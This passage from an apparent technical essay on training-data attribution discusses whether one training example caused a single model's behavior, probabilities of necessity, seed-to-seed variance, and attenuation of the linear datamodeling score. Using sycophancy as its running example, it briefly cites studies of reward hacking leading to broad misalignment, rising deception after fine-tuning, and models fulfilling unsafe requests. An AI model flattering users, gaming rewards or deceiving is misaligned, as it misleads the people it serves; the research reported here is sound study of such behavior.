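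Ilyas and colleagues reply that subsets close to the full dataset can miss the effect of a whole group, as with the photographs of planes. They also show that weights from half-size datasets can predict the effects of deleting images from the full one. When they removed groups of 10 to 1,280 chosen images from the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the predicted changes in margin had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. For about half of the 300 test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to make models misclassify the test image on average.

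This is good evidence that the weights can predict the effect of removing groups, but the weight of 5 on X is still wrong as a prediction about deleting X alone. The average is more useful to a developer whose next dataset may not include Y, although a real revision is unlikely to resemble a random half of the data. To find out whether X and Y together made the present recipe more sycophantic, an investigator can use the weights to identify the pair, then retrain on the full dataset without X and Y, using enough seeds to measure the difference. Here that difference is ten points. Only the search for the pair requires training on datasets that nobody would otherwise use.

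## What averages can say about a single model

Suppose a developer calls a model sycophantic if its rate of sycophancy exceeds a fixed limit. Over thousands of training runs, 60 percent of models trained on the full data are sycophantic, compared with 50 percent of models trained without example z. The developer released a model trained on the full data, and that model is sycophantic. Did z cause that model to be sycophantic?

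The runs support a general causal claim, that including z raises the chance of sycophancy by ten points. The question is about a singular claim, what z did in one run. Statisticians similarly distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) separates predicting what an intervention will do from judging what produced an outcome already observed, as a court does when it assigns blame. Dawid thinks that assigning blame requires some kind of counterfactual reasoning and that predicting effects does not. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes John Stuart Mill's 1843 warning that the effects of causes are generally much easier to study than the causes of effects.

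Attribution studies sometimes use an average over many models to answer a question about one model. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) retrained image generators with clusters of training images removed, to find which cluster mattered most to each generated image. Retraining with different seeds gave the same top cluster only 25 percent of the time, compared with 8.33 percent by chance. The paper therefore averaged the effects over seeds and used the result as the reference answer. This average shows which cluster matters most on average across seeds, but a different cluster may have mattered more in the model that produced the image.

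Comparing the released model with the average of several models retrained without the example mixes the example's effect with variation from the random seed. If the released model is run 10 of the ten-run table, with a rate of 28, and the average without A is 19, the difference is nine points. Eight of those points come from the seed, and would appear even if the example had no effect.

### Raising the chance of an outcome

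The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to get from chances to claims about what caused a single event. In his original 1973 theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He later extended the theory to events that happen by chance. If c and e both happened, e depends on c when e's chance at the time of c was higher than it would have been without c. A cause is anything connected to the effect by a chain of such dependences. On this account, the training example z was a cause if it raised the released model's chance of becoming sycophantic.

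By the time z enters training, the starting weights and the earlier batches are already fixed, so the relevant chances are those from that point on, which may not be 60 and 50 percent. If the developer saved a copy of the model just before z first appeared, the developer could continue training from that copy many times with z and many times without it. Much may still be undecided then, as it was in some of the half-trained models that Feng and colleagues trained further.

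A standard objection is that one thing can raise the chance of an outcome that another then causes. Suppose two gardeners independently spray the same weed, each with a product that works half the time. The weed dies, and an examination shows that the first product never got through the leaves. The first gardener raised the weed's chance of dying from 50 to 75 percent but did not kill it. Similarly, z might make sycophancy more likely on average, even though the flattery in the released model's run came entirely from other data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about a related problem, preemption, led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically.

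Another objection is that the released model may be one of those that would have been sycophantic anyway. Lewis replied that when an event is truly a matter of chance, there is no hidden fact about whether it would have happened without the cause. It might or might not have happened. This reply is weaker for training, because the seed seems to be such a hidden fact. If the arithmetic is repeatable, the same data and seed always give the same model.

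### The probability of necessity

If each run does have a definite outcome without z, one can ask how often the behavior depended on z. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For z, this is the share of sycophantic runs trained with z that would not have been sycophantic without it.

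Let p₁ be the probability of sycophancy with the example and p₀ the probability without it. If the investigator decides which runs include the example, so that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups, the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

The lower bound is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or zero if that is negative, and the upper bound is (1 − p₀)/p₁, or one if that is greater than one. If p₁ is 60 percent and p₀ is 50 percent, the bounds are 1/6 and 5/6.

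To see why, imagine 100 seeds, each with one outcome with z and one without it. The totals must be 60 and 50, but there are many ways to match the outcomes:

| Outcome for a seed | Effect never reverses | Outcomes unrelated | Most reversals possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic only with z | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Sycophantic either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Sycophantic only without z | 0 | 20 | 40 |
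| Not sycophantic either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Probability that z was necessary | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The average effect is ten points in every column. In the last column, z is necessary in most of the sycophantic runs, but the average is still ten points because z also prevents sycophancy in 40 other runs.

Courts face the same problem when someone with a disease blames an exposure. Some have required a relative risk (p₁ divided by p₀) above 2, since the lower bound then exceeds one half and the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the disease. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean case about smoking and lung cancer, adds that a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation was improbable, because the calculation gives only a minimum probability. For z the relative risk is 1.2, so the averages show neither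 that z was probably necessary nor that it probably wasn't.

Averages can show that an example was necessary in a particular run when the outcome never occurs without that example. In the ten-run table, two runs on the full data exceed the 25 percent limit and none do without C. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is then 1, so C was necessary in both runs, and the investigator doesn't need to know which seed produced which result. Removing either A or B alone reduces the number of runs above the limit from two to one, so the probability of necessity for each is between one half and one. Only the paired rows show that A was necessary in run 9 and B in run 10.

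### Evidence that would narrow the bounds

With 100 runs on each side, the estimates of p₁ and p₀ each have a standard error of about five percentage points, and with a million runs the error almost vanishes. But the bounds would still be 1/6 and 5/6, because we can estimate only the two totals from independent runs, and those are the same in every column of the table. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions or another kind of evidence.

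Paired seeds provide such evidence. Training with and without z on the same 100 seeds fills in the table directly. A developer who knows the released model's seed and can reproduce its training computation exactly needs only one more run to find out which row that model belongs to.

Assuming that z never prevents sycophancy also narrows the bounds. Under this assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, here 1/6. Epidemiologists may find it safe to assume that a poison never protects anyone, but monotonicity is harder to defend for training, where even a flattering example can change a run in ways unrelated to its content. Example C raises the rate with some seeds and lowers it with others.

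Details of the particular run also help bound the probability that z was necessary. Suppose the developer tests a copy of the model saved just before z appears. In half of the runs, this copy already flatters users a lot, and 90 percent of those runs end up sycophantic with z and 80 percent without it. In the other half, the figures are 30 and 20 percent. The overall averages are still 60 and 50 percent, but if the released model came from the first half, the probability that z was necessary is only between 1/9 and 2/9. If it came from the second half, the probability is at least 1/3 and may be 1. In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki (2012) used characteristics measured in each case to derive narrower bounds of this sort, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them with partial knowledge of the causal structure.

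### Causes that were not necessary

Even an exact probability of necessity can leave out cases in which the training example contributed to the behavior. Greenland and Robins (1988) explain why in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. If 24 people develop leukemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation, six more than would have without it, the radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that it contributed to all 24, although 18 of the patients would still have developed leukemia within the 20 years without it.

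Greenland and Robins call the six extra cases excess cases, and they call any case to which the exposure contributed an etiologic case. With a perfect comparison group, we can count the excess cases, but we need assumptions about the biology to determine how many of the others were etiologic. In their most extreme example, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell lands in the trench. The bullet caused the death even if the shell would have killed the soldier anyway.

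Training can work the same way. Suppose z teaches a model to flatter before other data can, as the first of two duplicates may. The model would have learned to flatter without z, so even a perfectly paired comparison of the final models with and without z shows no effect. Testing copies saved during both runs would show that the flattery started earlier with z. Whether to blame z depends on the purpose. Deleting z would not have prevented the flattery, but z may still be where this model learned it.

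### The case for a fact about the single run

Pearl's approach derives counterfactuals from functions that turn causes and chance into outcomes. Dawid considers such functions inappropriate for predicting the effects of interventions. In medicine they are assumptions, because nobody can rerun a patient's life without a drug. In training, the function is a program, so anyone with the code, the data and the random choices can run it again without the training example z. On Pearl's approach, the result shows how the released model would have behaved without z.

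Researchers who simulate epidemics have a similar advantage over anyone who studies real patients. As Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, a simulation with matched randomness can identify which infections a vaccine would have prevented and which would have happened anyway.

Speck and Shepard (2026) show in *Learned, Then Lost* that the corresponding experiment is possible for a language model. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. In three versions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a short passage about a real person, a matching passage about an invented one, or random characters. The fourth version kept the original row. For each seed, the weights were bit-for-bit identical until the replacement and every later step was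 repeatable, so any difference between final models with the same seed came from that row.

Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage. The distance between the final weights of the disturbed and undisturbed runs was still 44 percent of the typical distance between models with different seeds. The replacement's content hardly affected how far the weights moved, since random characters moved them about as far as fluent prose. The study's main measure was how much the loss rises along a straight line between two models' weights. Between a disturbed run and the undisturbed run with the same seed, the rise was 3 percent of the rise between models with different seeds. The researchers detected no difference in this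 measure between the two prose passages, and matching the results by seed barely made that comparison more precise.

So the single-run effect was real and exactly repeatable, but much of it had little to do with the text's content. The probability of necessity has a similar problem. Suppose that deleting any example changes the rest of a run so much that the new outcome is unrelated to the old one. Then the middle column of the table applies, and z was necessary in half of the sycophantic runs. But deleting an irrelevant example, which leaves the overall chance of sycophancy at 60 percent, would still prevent it in 40 percent of the sycophantic runs. A rerun without sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that z's content was responsible.

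### The case for convention

The opposing view is that "the same run without z" has no single meaning, so someone has to choose one. Reusing the seed doesn't remove the need to choose. A typical random-number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each random event takes the next number. Buffalo and colleagues describe a simulated vaccine that does nothing but requires one extra random draw for each person who receives it. These draws shift the rest of the sequence, so people who had no contact with the vaccine may get different infections.

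Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that extra draws elsewhere can't change it. But someone has to decide which events in the two simulations count as the same. Suppose a patient sees an infectious nurse in one simulation and an equally infectious colleague in the other. The random number that decides whether the patient is infected could be labeled by the appointment, in which case it stays the same, or by the two people who meet, in which case it changes. If it is labeled by the people, there is no valid answer to what would have happened to this patient, although the average effect is still valid. Buffalo and colleagues call the choice a modeling assumption and "not automatable".

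The same choice arises in training. When dropout switches off part of the network at step 500, that random pattern could belong to the step or to the examples the model sees at that step. If removing z moves an example from step 500 to step 499, the example keeps its pattern if patterns belong to examples, but gets the pattern for step 499 if they belong to steps. There are also different ways to fill z's place in its batch.

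Even when a single random draw decides the outcome, the outcomes with and without z can be paired in several ways. Suppose a program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 to decide whether a model flatters. With z, the model flatters if u is below 0.6. Without z, the program could make it flatter if u is below 0.5, or if u is at least 0.5. Both rules give a 50 percent chance of flattery, so we couldn't distinguish them with any number of separate runs. Yet z was necessary in 1/6 of the flattering cases under the first rule and 5/6 under the second.

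*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) makes the general point that data from observing and intervening in the world do not identify a unique mechanism connecting chance to outcomes. It proposes choosing the mechanism by a criterion such as the lowest variance in the estimated effects. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) instead proposes a rule called counterfactual stability, under which an observed outcome may not switch to another if the intervention multiplies the observed outcome's probability by at least as much as the other's. With only two outcomes, this means that an intervention that makes one outcome more likely never switches a case from that outcome to the other.

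For z, both proposals lead to the first column of the table, which gives an answer of 1/6. Low variance is a good reason to pair runs this way when estimating an average, but it isn't evidence about what would have happened in the released model's run. The stability rule is more intuitive, although other mechanisms also satisfy it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) acknowledges this and argues that the usual mechanism is still the natural choice under a classic theory of how people choose between options.

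### How much depends on the choice

Defenders of the single-run effect can reply that the developer used one particular program, so its rules are facts about the run, not choices. If the program contains the first rule for u, the answer for that program is 1/6. This reply is good when the program's rules fully determine the run without z, but less convincing when the answer depends on an incidental detail of the code, such as how a shuffling routine orders a dataset with one fewer example. Two developers could then train identical models on identical data, delete the same example, and reach opposite conclusions because they used different software libraries.

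An investigator can test for such accidents by adding a blank example, analogous to Buffalo and colleagues' inactive vaccine, and repeating the run. The blank's loss has zero weight, so it can't teach the model anything. If the sycophancy rate still changes, the pairing has failed to hold everything else fixed. An unchanged rate doesn't prove that the pairing is sound.

The choice also matters less if the reasonable versions agree. Starting from a copy saved just before z appears, the developer could rerun the rest of training without z in 20 defensible ways, varying what replaces z and which random choices carry over. If 18 of the reruns are free of sycophancy, while nearly all reruns that delete an unrelated example remain sycophantic, the developer can reasonably say that z made this model sycophantic. If only ten are free of it, the claim depends on which way of rerunning training the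 developer adopts as the standard, and the developer would have to state that choice. It would then be more defensible to claim that z raised this model's chance of becoming sycophantic, provided that more than half of the continuations with z turn out sycophantic.

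## How much models differ when only the random seed changes

The earlier estimate of 390 runs on each side assumed that a model's sycophancy rate has a standard deviation of five points between runs. If it were half a point, about four runs on each side would be enough, and the effect on one model would nearly equal the average effect over many models. The spread depends heavily on what one measures.

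### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. A run's advantage on some images barely carried over to others. When Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

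Single predictions were far less stable. The models classified one picture correctly in 36.2 percent of runs and another in 60.7 percent. They got both right in 21.83 percent of runs, close to the 21.97 percent expected if the two errors were unrelated. Each run makes hundreds of these nearly unrelated errors, so bad luck on some pictures cancels good luck on others. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new pictures would have a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points across runs. The instability of single predictions is a problem for attribution research, which mostly tries to explain the result on a single test item.

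Average accuracy was steady across seeds only when the test resembled the training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Tests of sycophancy often put a chatbot in situations unlike its training conversations, so their scores may also vary more between seeds.

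In language models too, average scores vary less across seeds than individual answers do. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed set the starting weights and the makeup of the batches. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size. But agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two models with the same score often got different questions right.

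*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with five of these seeds gave each possible next word. The models differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and least on common words such as "the". For part of early training, they grew less alike even as each model's loss fell. An average loss can therefore look stable while the loss on a prompt about an obscure person still depends heavily on the seed.

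### Separating runs from evaluation noise

Part of the spread between models' scores comes from the test itself. A chatbot that samples its answers gets a slightly different sycophancy rate each time, and a model may back down on the particular questions chosen without being more sycophantic in general. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these sources for reinforcement-learning agents. Applied to a chatbot, with R runs, Q questions and K sampled answers to each question, its formula for the variance of the average score is

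σ²(run)/R + σ²(run × question)/(RQ) + σ²(answer)/(RQK) + σ²(question)/Q.

The first term comes from lasting differences between runs, and the second from questions that are harder for some runs than for others. The third comes from sampling answers. The last comes from questions that are hard for every model, and it cancels when models are compared on the same questions. Sampling more answers shrinks only the third term. Adding questions shrinks every term except the first, which only more runs can reduce.

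*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to questions from the variance due to sampled answers, using a single model. Analyzing one model can't show how much a second training run would differ from the first.

With several runs, Jordan's formula isolates the lasting differences:

σ²(run) ≈ Q/(Q − 1) × [V − (1/Q²) Σ vᵢ].

V is the variance of the whole score across runs, and vᵢ is the variance across runs of the score on question i. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and each draws a sycophantic answer in 20 percent of runs. Each vᵢ is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, the sycophancy rate would have a variance of 0.16/100, which is a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is five points, the standard deviation due to lasting differences between runs is √(25 − 16), or about three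 points. An investigator who tested each model on very many questions would then need about 140 runs on each side instead of 390. With only a few runs, the estimate is rough, and the estimated variance due to lasting differences can be negative.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, separated evaluation noise from differences between training seeds for image generators. They trained 25 models from different seeds and scored each one ten times, using a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. The standard deviation was 0.137 across repeated scores of one model and 0.438 across the models' averages. Each average contains evaluation noise of about 0.137/√10 = 0.043, but removing it lowers the spread between models only to 0.436. Error bars based on repeated scores of a single model would have been less than a third as wide as they should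 be.

In other settings, the differences between training runs can be similar in size to the noise from evaluating a single model. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model from its own answers to math problems. Three training runs differed by about 0.3 points, while repeated evaluations of a single model on an 83-problem test had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8. Error bars from a single model would be much less misleading in this case.

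### Behavior rates after fine-tuning

The same set of runs can give consistent results on one behavior and vary widely on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three runs that fine-tuned a language model on identical data to reason in Greek. The model always gave its most likely answer, so sampling added no noise to the scores.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
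|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The models never reasoned in Greek before fine-tuning, so one run is already good evidence that the data taught them to. But a single run is very poor evidence about the average score, which has a standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds. The 7.7-point gap between seeds is larger than any effect of data or training recipe that the researchers measured. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 4.4 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 2 to 28.

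Harmful behavior can also vary with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small chatbots on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the rate ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds. Randomness in sampling the answers would typically spread five such scores over less than five percentage points on its own. Still, fine-tuning raised the rate substantially in every combination, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

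Feng and colleagues' arithmetic models are a more extreme case. Their rate of admitting failure ranged from 19 to 85 percent, even though the runs differed only in rounding. Dufour and colleagues similarly repeated one run 24 times with every intended random choice fixed. Rounding differences moved the final weights apart by 5 to 6 percent of their overall size, but the aggregate image score had a standard deviation of only 0.047, below its evaluation noise.

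Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of seeds and data on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment when its description mentions survival instead of mortality. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for each combination. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general-knowledge test did. For some biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

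Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by their overall pattern of biases. Models that shared a pretrained starting point resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. They conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

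The ordering is convincing, although 0.104 is a weak separation. It is less certain that pretraining data is the cause, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. Even so, someone who looks for the source of a behavior only in the fine-tuning data may be looking at the wrong stage of training.

A large enough effect can be detected with very few runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether training a model on synthetic documents can stop it from becoming broadly misaligned after it learns to exploit flaws in its reward. Its main error bars treat evaluation scores as the unit, which can understate the variation between runs, so the paper repeats the comparisons with one score per run. The p-value was 0.008, the smallest possible with four or five runs per condition, which requires every run in one condition to score above every run in the other. Whole training recipes can differ that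 much, but a single example almost never has so large an effect.

### Runs that fall into two groups

A standard deviation describes the spread between runs poorly when each run either learns something or doesn't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. Repeating the pretraining would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 copies of the pretrained model, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They then continued training each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions.

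When the questions made up 5 percent of the data, most copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25 percent, the score for guessing. When the questions made up more than 20 percent of the data, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. The split at 10 percent remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the all-or-nothing scoring of answers didn't cause it.

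Here more data of one kind mainly changed how many runs learned the format. As with examples A and B, the average alone can't distinguish that from a small improvement in every run. Imagine that a quarter of runs yield chatbots with a sycophancy rate of 50 percent and the rest yield chatbots with a rate of 10 percent. The mean is 20 percent, which describes none of them. Some suspect data might raise the mean by two points in either of two ways:

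- It raises every run's rate by two points.
- It moves an extra 5 percent of runs into the sycophantic group.

In the first case, the gap between the groups makes the effect hard to detect. The standard deviation across all runs is about 17 points, so detecting a two-point shift in the mean takes about 1,200 runs on each side. If rates within each group have a standard deviation of only two points, comparing runs within the same group reduces this to about 16. In the second case, detecting the change in the share of runs in each group takes about 1,250 runs on each side, and comparing only within groups would miss it altogether. An investigator should therefore report how many runs land in each group as well as the average within each group.

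Small experiments can easily miss a group of runs. If a quarter of runs are sycophantic, three runs have a 42 percent chance of including none, and ten runs still have a 6 percent chance. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects were the same. The best model was nearly perfect on unfamiliar kinds of picture with most seeds, but did much worse with one seed in five. Another model did much worse with two in five. The main results are medians over five seeds, which hide these failures, though a footnote mentions them. The Greek run with seed 43 may be a similar failure, but three runs can't establish that there are two groups.

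Skills may also appear suddenly, at a time that depends on the seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the PolyPythias models a single prompt that required continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. In some of the smallest models, it never jumped. A developer who stops training at a fixed step may therefore find that some models have a skill and others lack it, a difference that longer training would have removed.

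A behavior can have the same cause in two training runs even if its level differs between them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a phase in which small language models do worse than chance at choosing between names. At the low point, accuracy was 14.7 percent in one run and 36.3 percent in another. But when the researchers removed a repeated name from the prompt, the models' preference moved toward the right answer in all nine runs they tested. Although they changed the prompt and not the training data, the result shows that an intervention can have a consistent effect on a behavior whose level varies widely.

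### Scale and a shared starting point

Larger models vary less between seeds on some measurements. In Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task, all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Zhao and colleagues saw no split between seeds in Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mixture where the smaller model's seeds had split. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they began.

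In other results, larger models varied about as much as smaller ones, or more. The two unstable PolyPythias runs, whose loss spiked partway through training, were both at the largest size. In Dufour and colleagues' image generators, the standard deviation stayed at 1 to 2 percent of the score across four model sizes, and longer training barely reduced it. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. After removing the noise due to the finite test set, Jordan estimated the standard deviation at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

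Seeds may matter most when a model is only just able to learn something, which would explain most of these results. A larger model could be well past that point on one skill and only just reaching it on another. If so, a large model's consistency across seeds on easy tasks is weak evidence that a behavior it has only begun to show will also be consistent. This would not explain the image generators, whose scores improved smoothly but still varied as much across seeds.

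Fine-tuning BERT can also give inconsistent results even when every run starts from the same pretrained model. Results from the larger version varied about 60 times as much as those from the image classifiers that Jordan trained from scratch, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Even if three fine-tuning runs from the same base produce similar sycophancy rates, a second pretraining run might have produced a base that responds differently to the same fine-tuning data.

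### Large models with few repeated runs

There is very little evidence on that last possibility for large models. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models with seven billion weights that another team trained from different seeds, but the saved copies are not public. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes seed variation as too expensive to measure at large scale and proposes using the variation in score among the last few saved copies of a single run instead. That may be a fair guide to ordinary variation between seeds, but it can't reveal a second group of runs, because a run that failed to learn a skill can go on failing in every late copy.

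Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than pretraining, but researchers often repeat it only a few times, if at all. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as bad car-repair advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, directly test whether data produced a behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports three seeds for each dataset used to fine-tune GPT-4o. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and its researchers acknowledge that their error bars leave out variation between runs. That variation is less likely to explain the paper's finding that deception rose across many models, because chance would have had to push many runs in the same direction, but it could by itself produce a difference between two particular models.

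*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also uses one fine-tuning run per setting, but its researchers repeated one setting five times, drawing different documents from the same pool each time. They judged the rates consistent enough to treat single runs as reasonable estimates for that kind of setting. Their check covers the choice of documents, which matters for a subset-averaged effect, but they note that it does not cover training's other random choices.

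Explanations of a model's behavior can be less repeatable than the behavior itself. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites work by Nasermoghadasi on features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers try to interpret. Of 146 features that passed a strict significance test, the strongest ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds, which an investigator who trained only one model could not have known.

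## How well attribution methods predict the results of retraining

Variation between runs also makes attribution methods hard to test. A method predicts how a measurement would change without certain data, so the natural test is to retrain without that data and compare the actual change with the prediction. When retraining is noisy, even a perfect method will often appear wrong. How often this happens depends on how much data researchers remove and how many seeds they average over.

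### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with TRAK. It has five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, usually half of the full dataset.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average the measurement over them.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
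4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by average measurement, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat this for other measurements, usually the losses on many test items, and average the correlations.

Suppose a method gives four examples the scores 3, 1, −1 and −2, and researchers retrain on four subsets of two examples each.

| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Average sycophancy rate |
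|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4 | 24 |
| First and third | 2 | 21 |
| Second and fourth | −1 | 22 |
| Third and fourth | −3 | 18 |

The method puts the middle two subsets in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Real tests are much larger. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each, so a single benchmark required training at least 500 models.

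### What a high score rewards

Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as a test of how well a method ranks data by mean influence. The LDS averages over seeds, so a method gets no credit for predicting the peculiarities of one run. But it mostly measures how well a method predicts effects averaged over subsets, and removing half the data is very different from removing one example.

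The two duplicates X and Y from earlier, which each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, show the difference. Suppose nothing else in the data affects the result. A method that correctly gives both copies a score of zero predicts the same result for every subset and gets no credit, while a method that gives each copy 5 points has a correlation of about 0.82 with the results of training on random halves of the data.

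The score also doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. Multiplying every attribution score by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the subsets. Neither does adding the same amount to every attribution score, because the subsets are all the same size. A method can therefore get a high score without estimating how many points of sycophancy an example adds.

A single important example barely affects a method's score. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, an example with 20 times the typical effect accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between models retrained on random halves of the data. A method could miss that example completely and still score 0.99. This is a serious limitation for investigators, who are usually looking for such an example.

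Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS for other kinds of distributional influence. They removed random tenths of two small training sets and ranked the removals by how much they changed the mean and the variance. The top removals in the two rankings overlapped by only 8 percent in one setting and 11 percent in the other, about what chance would produce. The variances are rough estimates from 50 seeds per dataset, which lowers the overlap. Still, only unrolled differentiation had any success in predicting the changes in variance, so a good ordinary LDS gives little reason to trust a method on an example like C, which changes the spread but not the mean.

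### How noise lowers the score

As before, U(S) is the measurement after training on subset S, averaged over all possible seeds. Researchers observe only the average of R runs, which is U(S) plus some noise. Let σ²(data) be the variance of U(S) from one subset to another, and σ²(seed) the variance between runs on the same subset. The noise-to-signal ratio is

λ = σ²(seed)/σ²(data).

Averaging R independent runs divides the noise variance by R, so the observed averages have a variance of

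σ²(data) + σ²(seed)/R = σ²(data) × (1 + λ/R).

The noise in the retrained models is unrelated to the method's predictions, so it does not change their covariance with the results. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and only the standard deviation of the results has grown. Therefore

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Vary and colleagues applied it to the LDS. They estimated λ from large collections of retrained models: image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, BERT fine-tuned on QNLI (which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question), and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The ratios below are medians over test items. The last three columns give the highest correlation that a perfect method could be expected to reach.

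| Dataset | Noise-to-signal ratio | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation. If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution, the rank correlations for CIFAR-10 are slightly lower, at about 0.46, 0.75 and 0.92.

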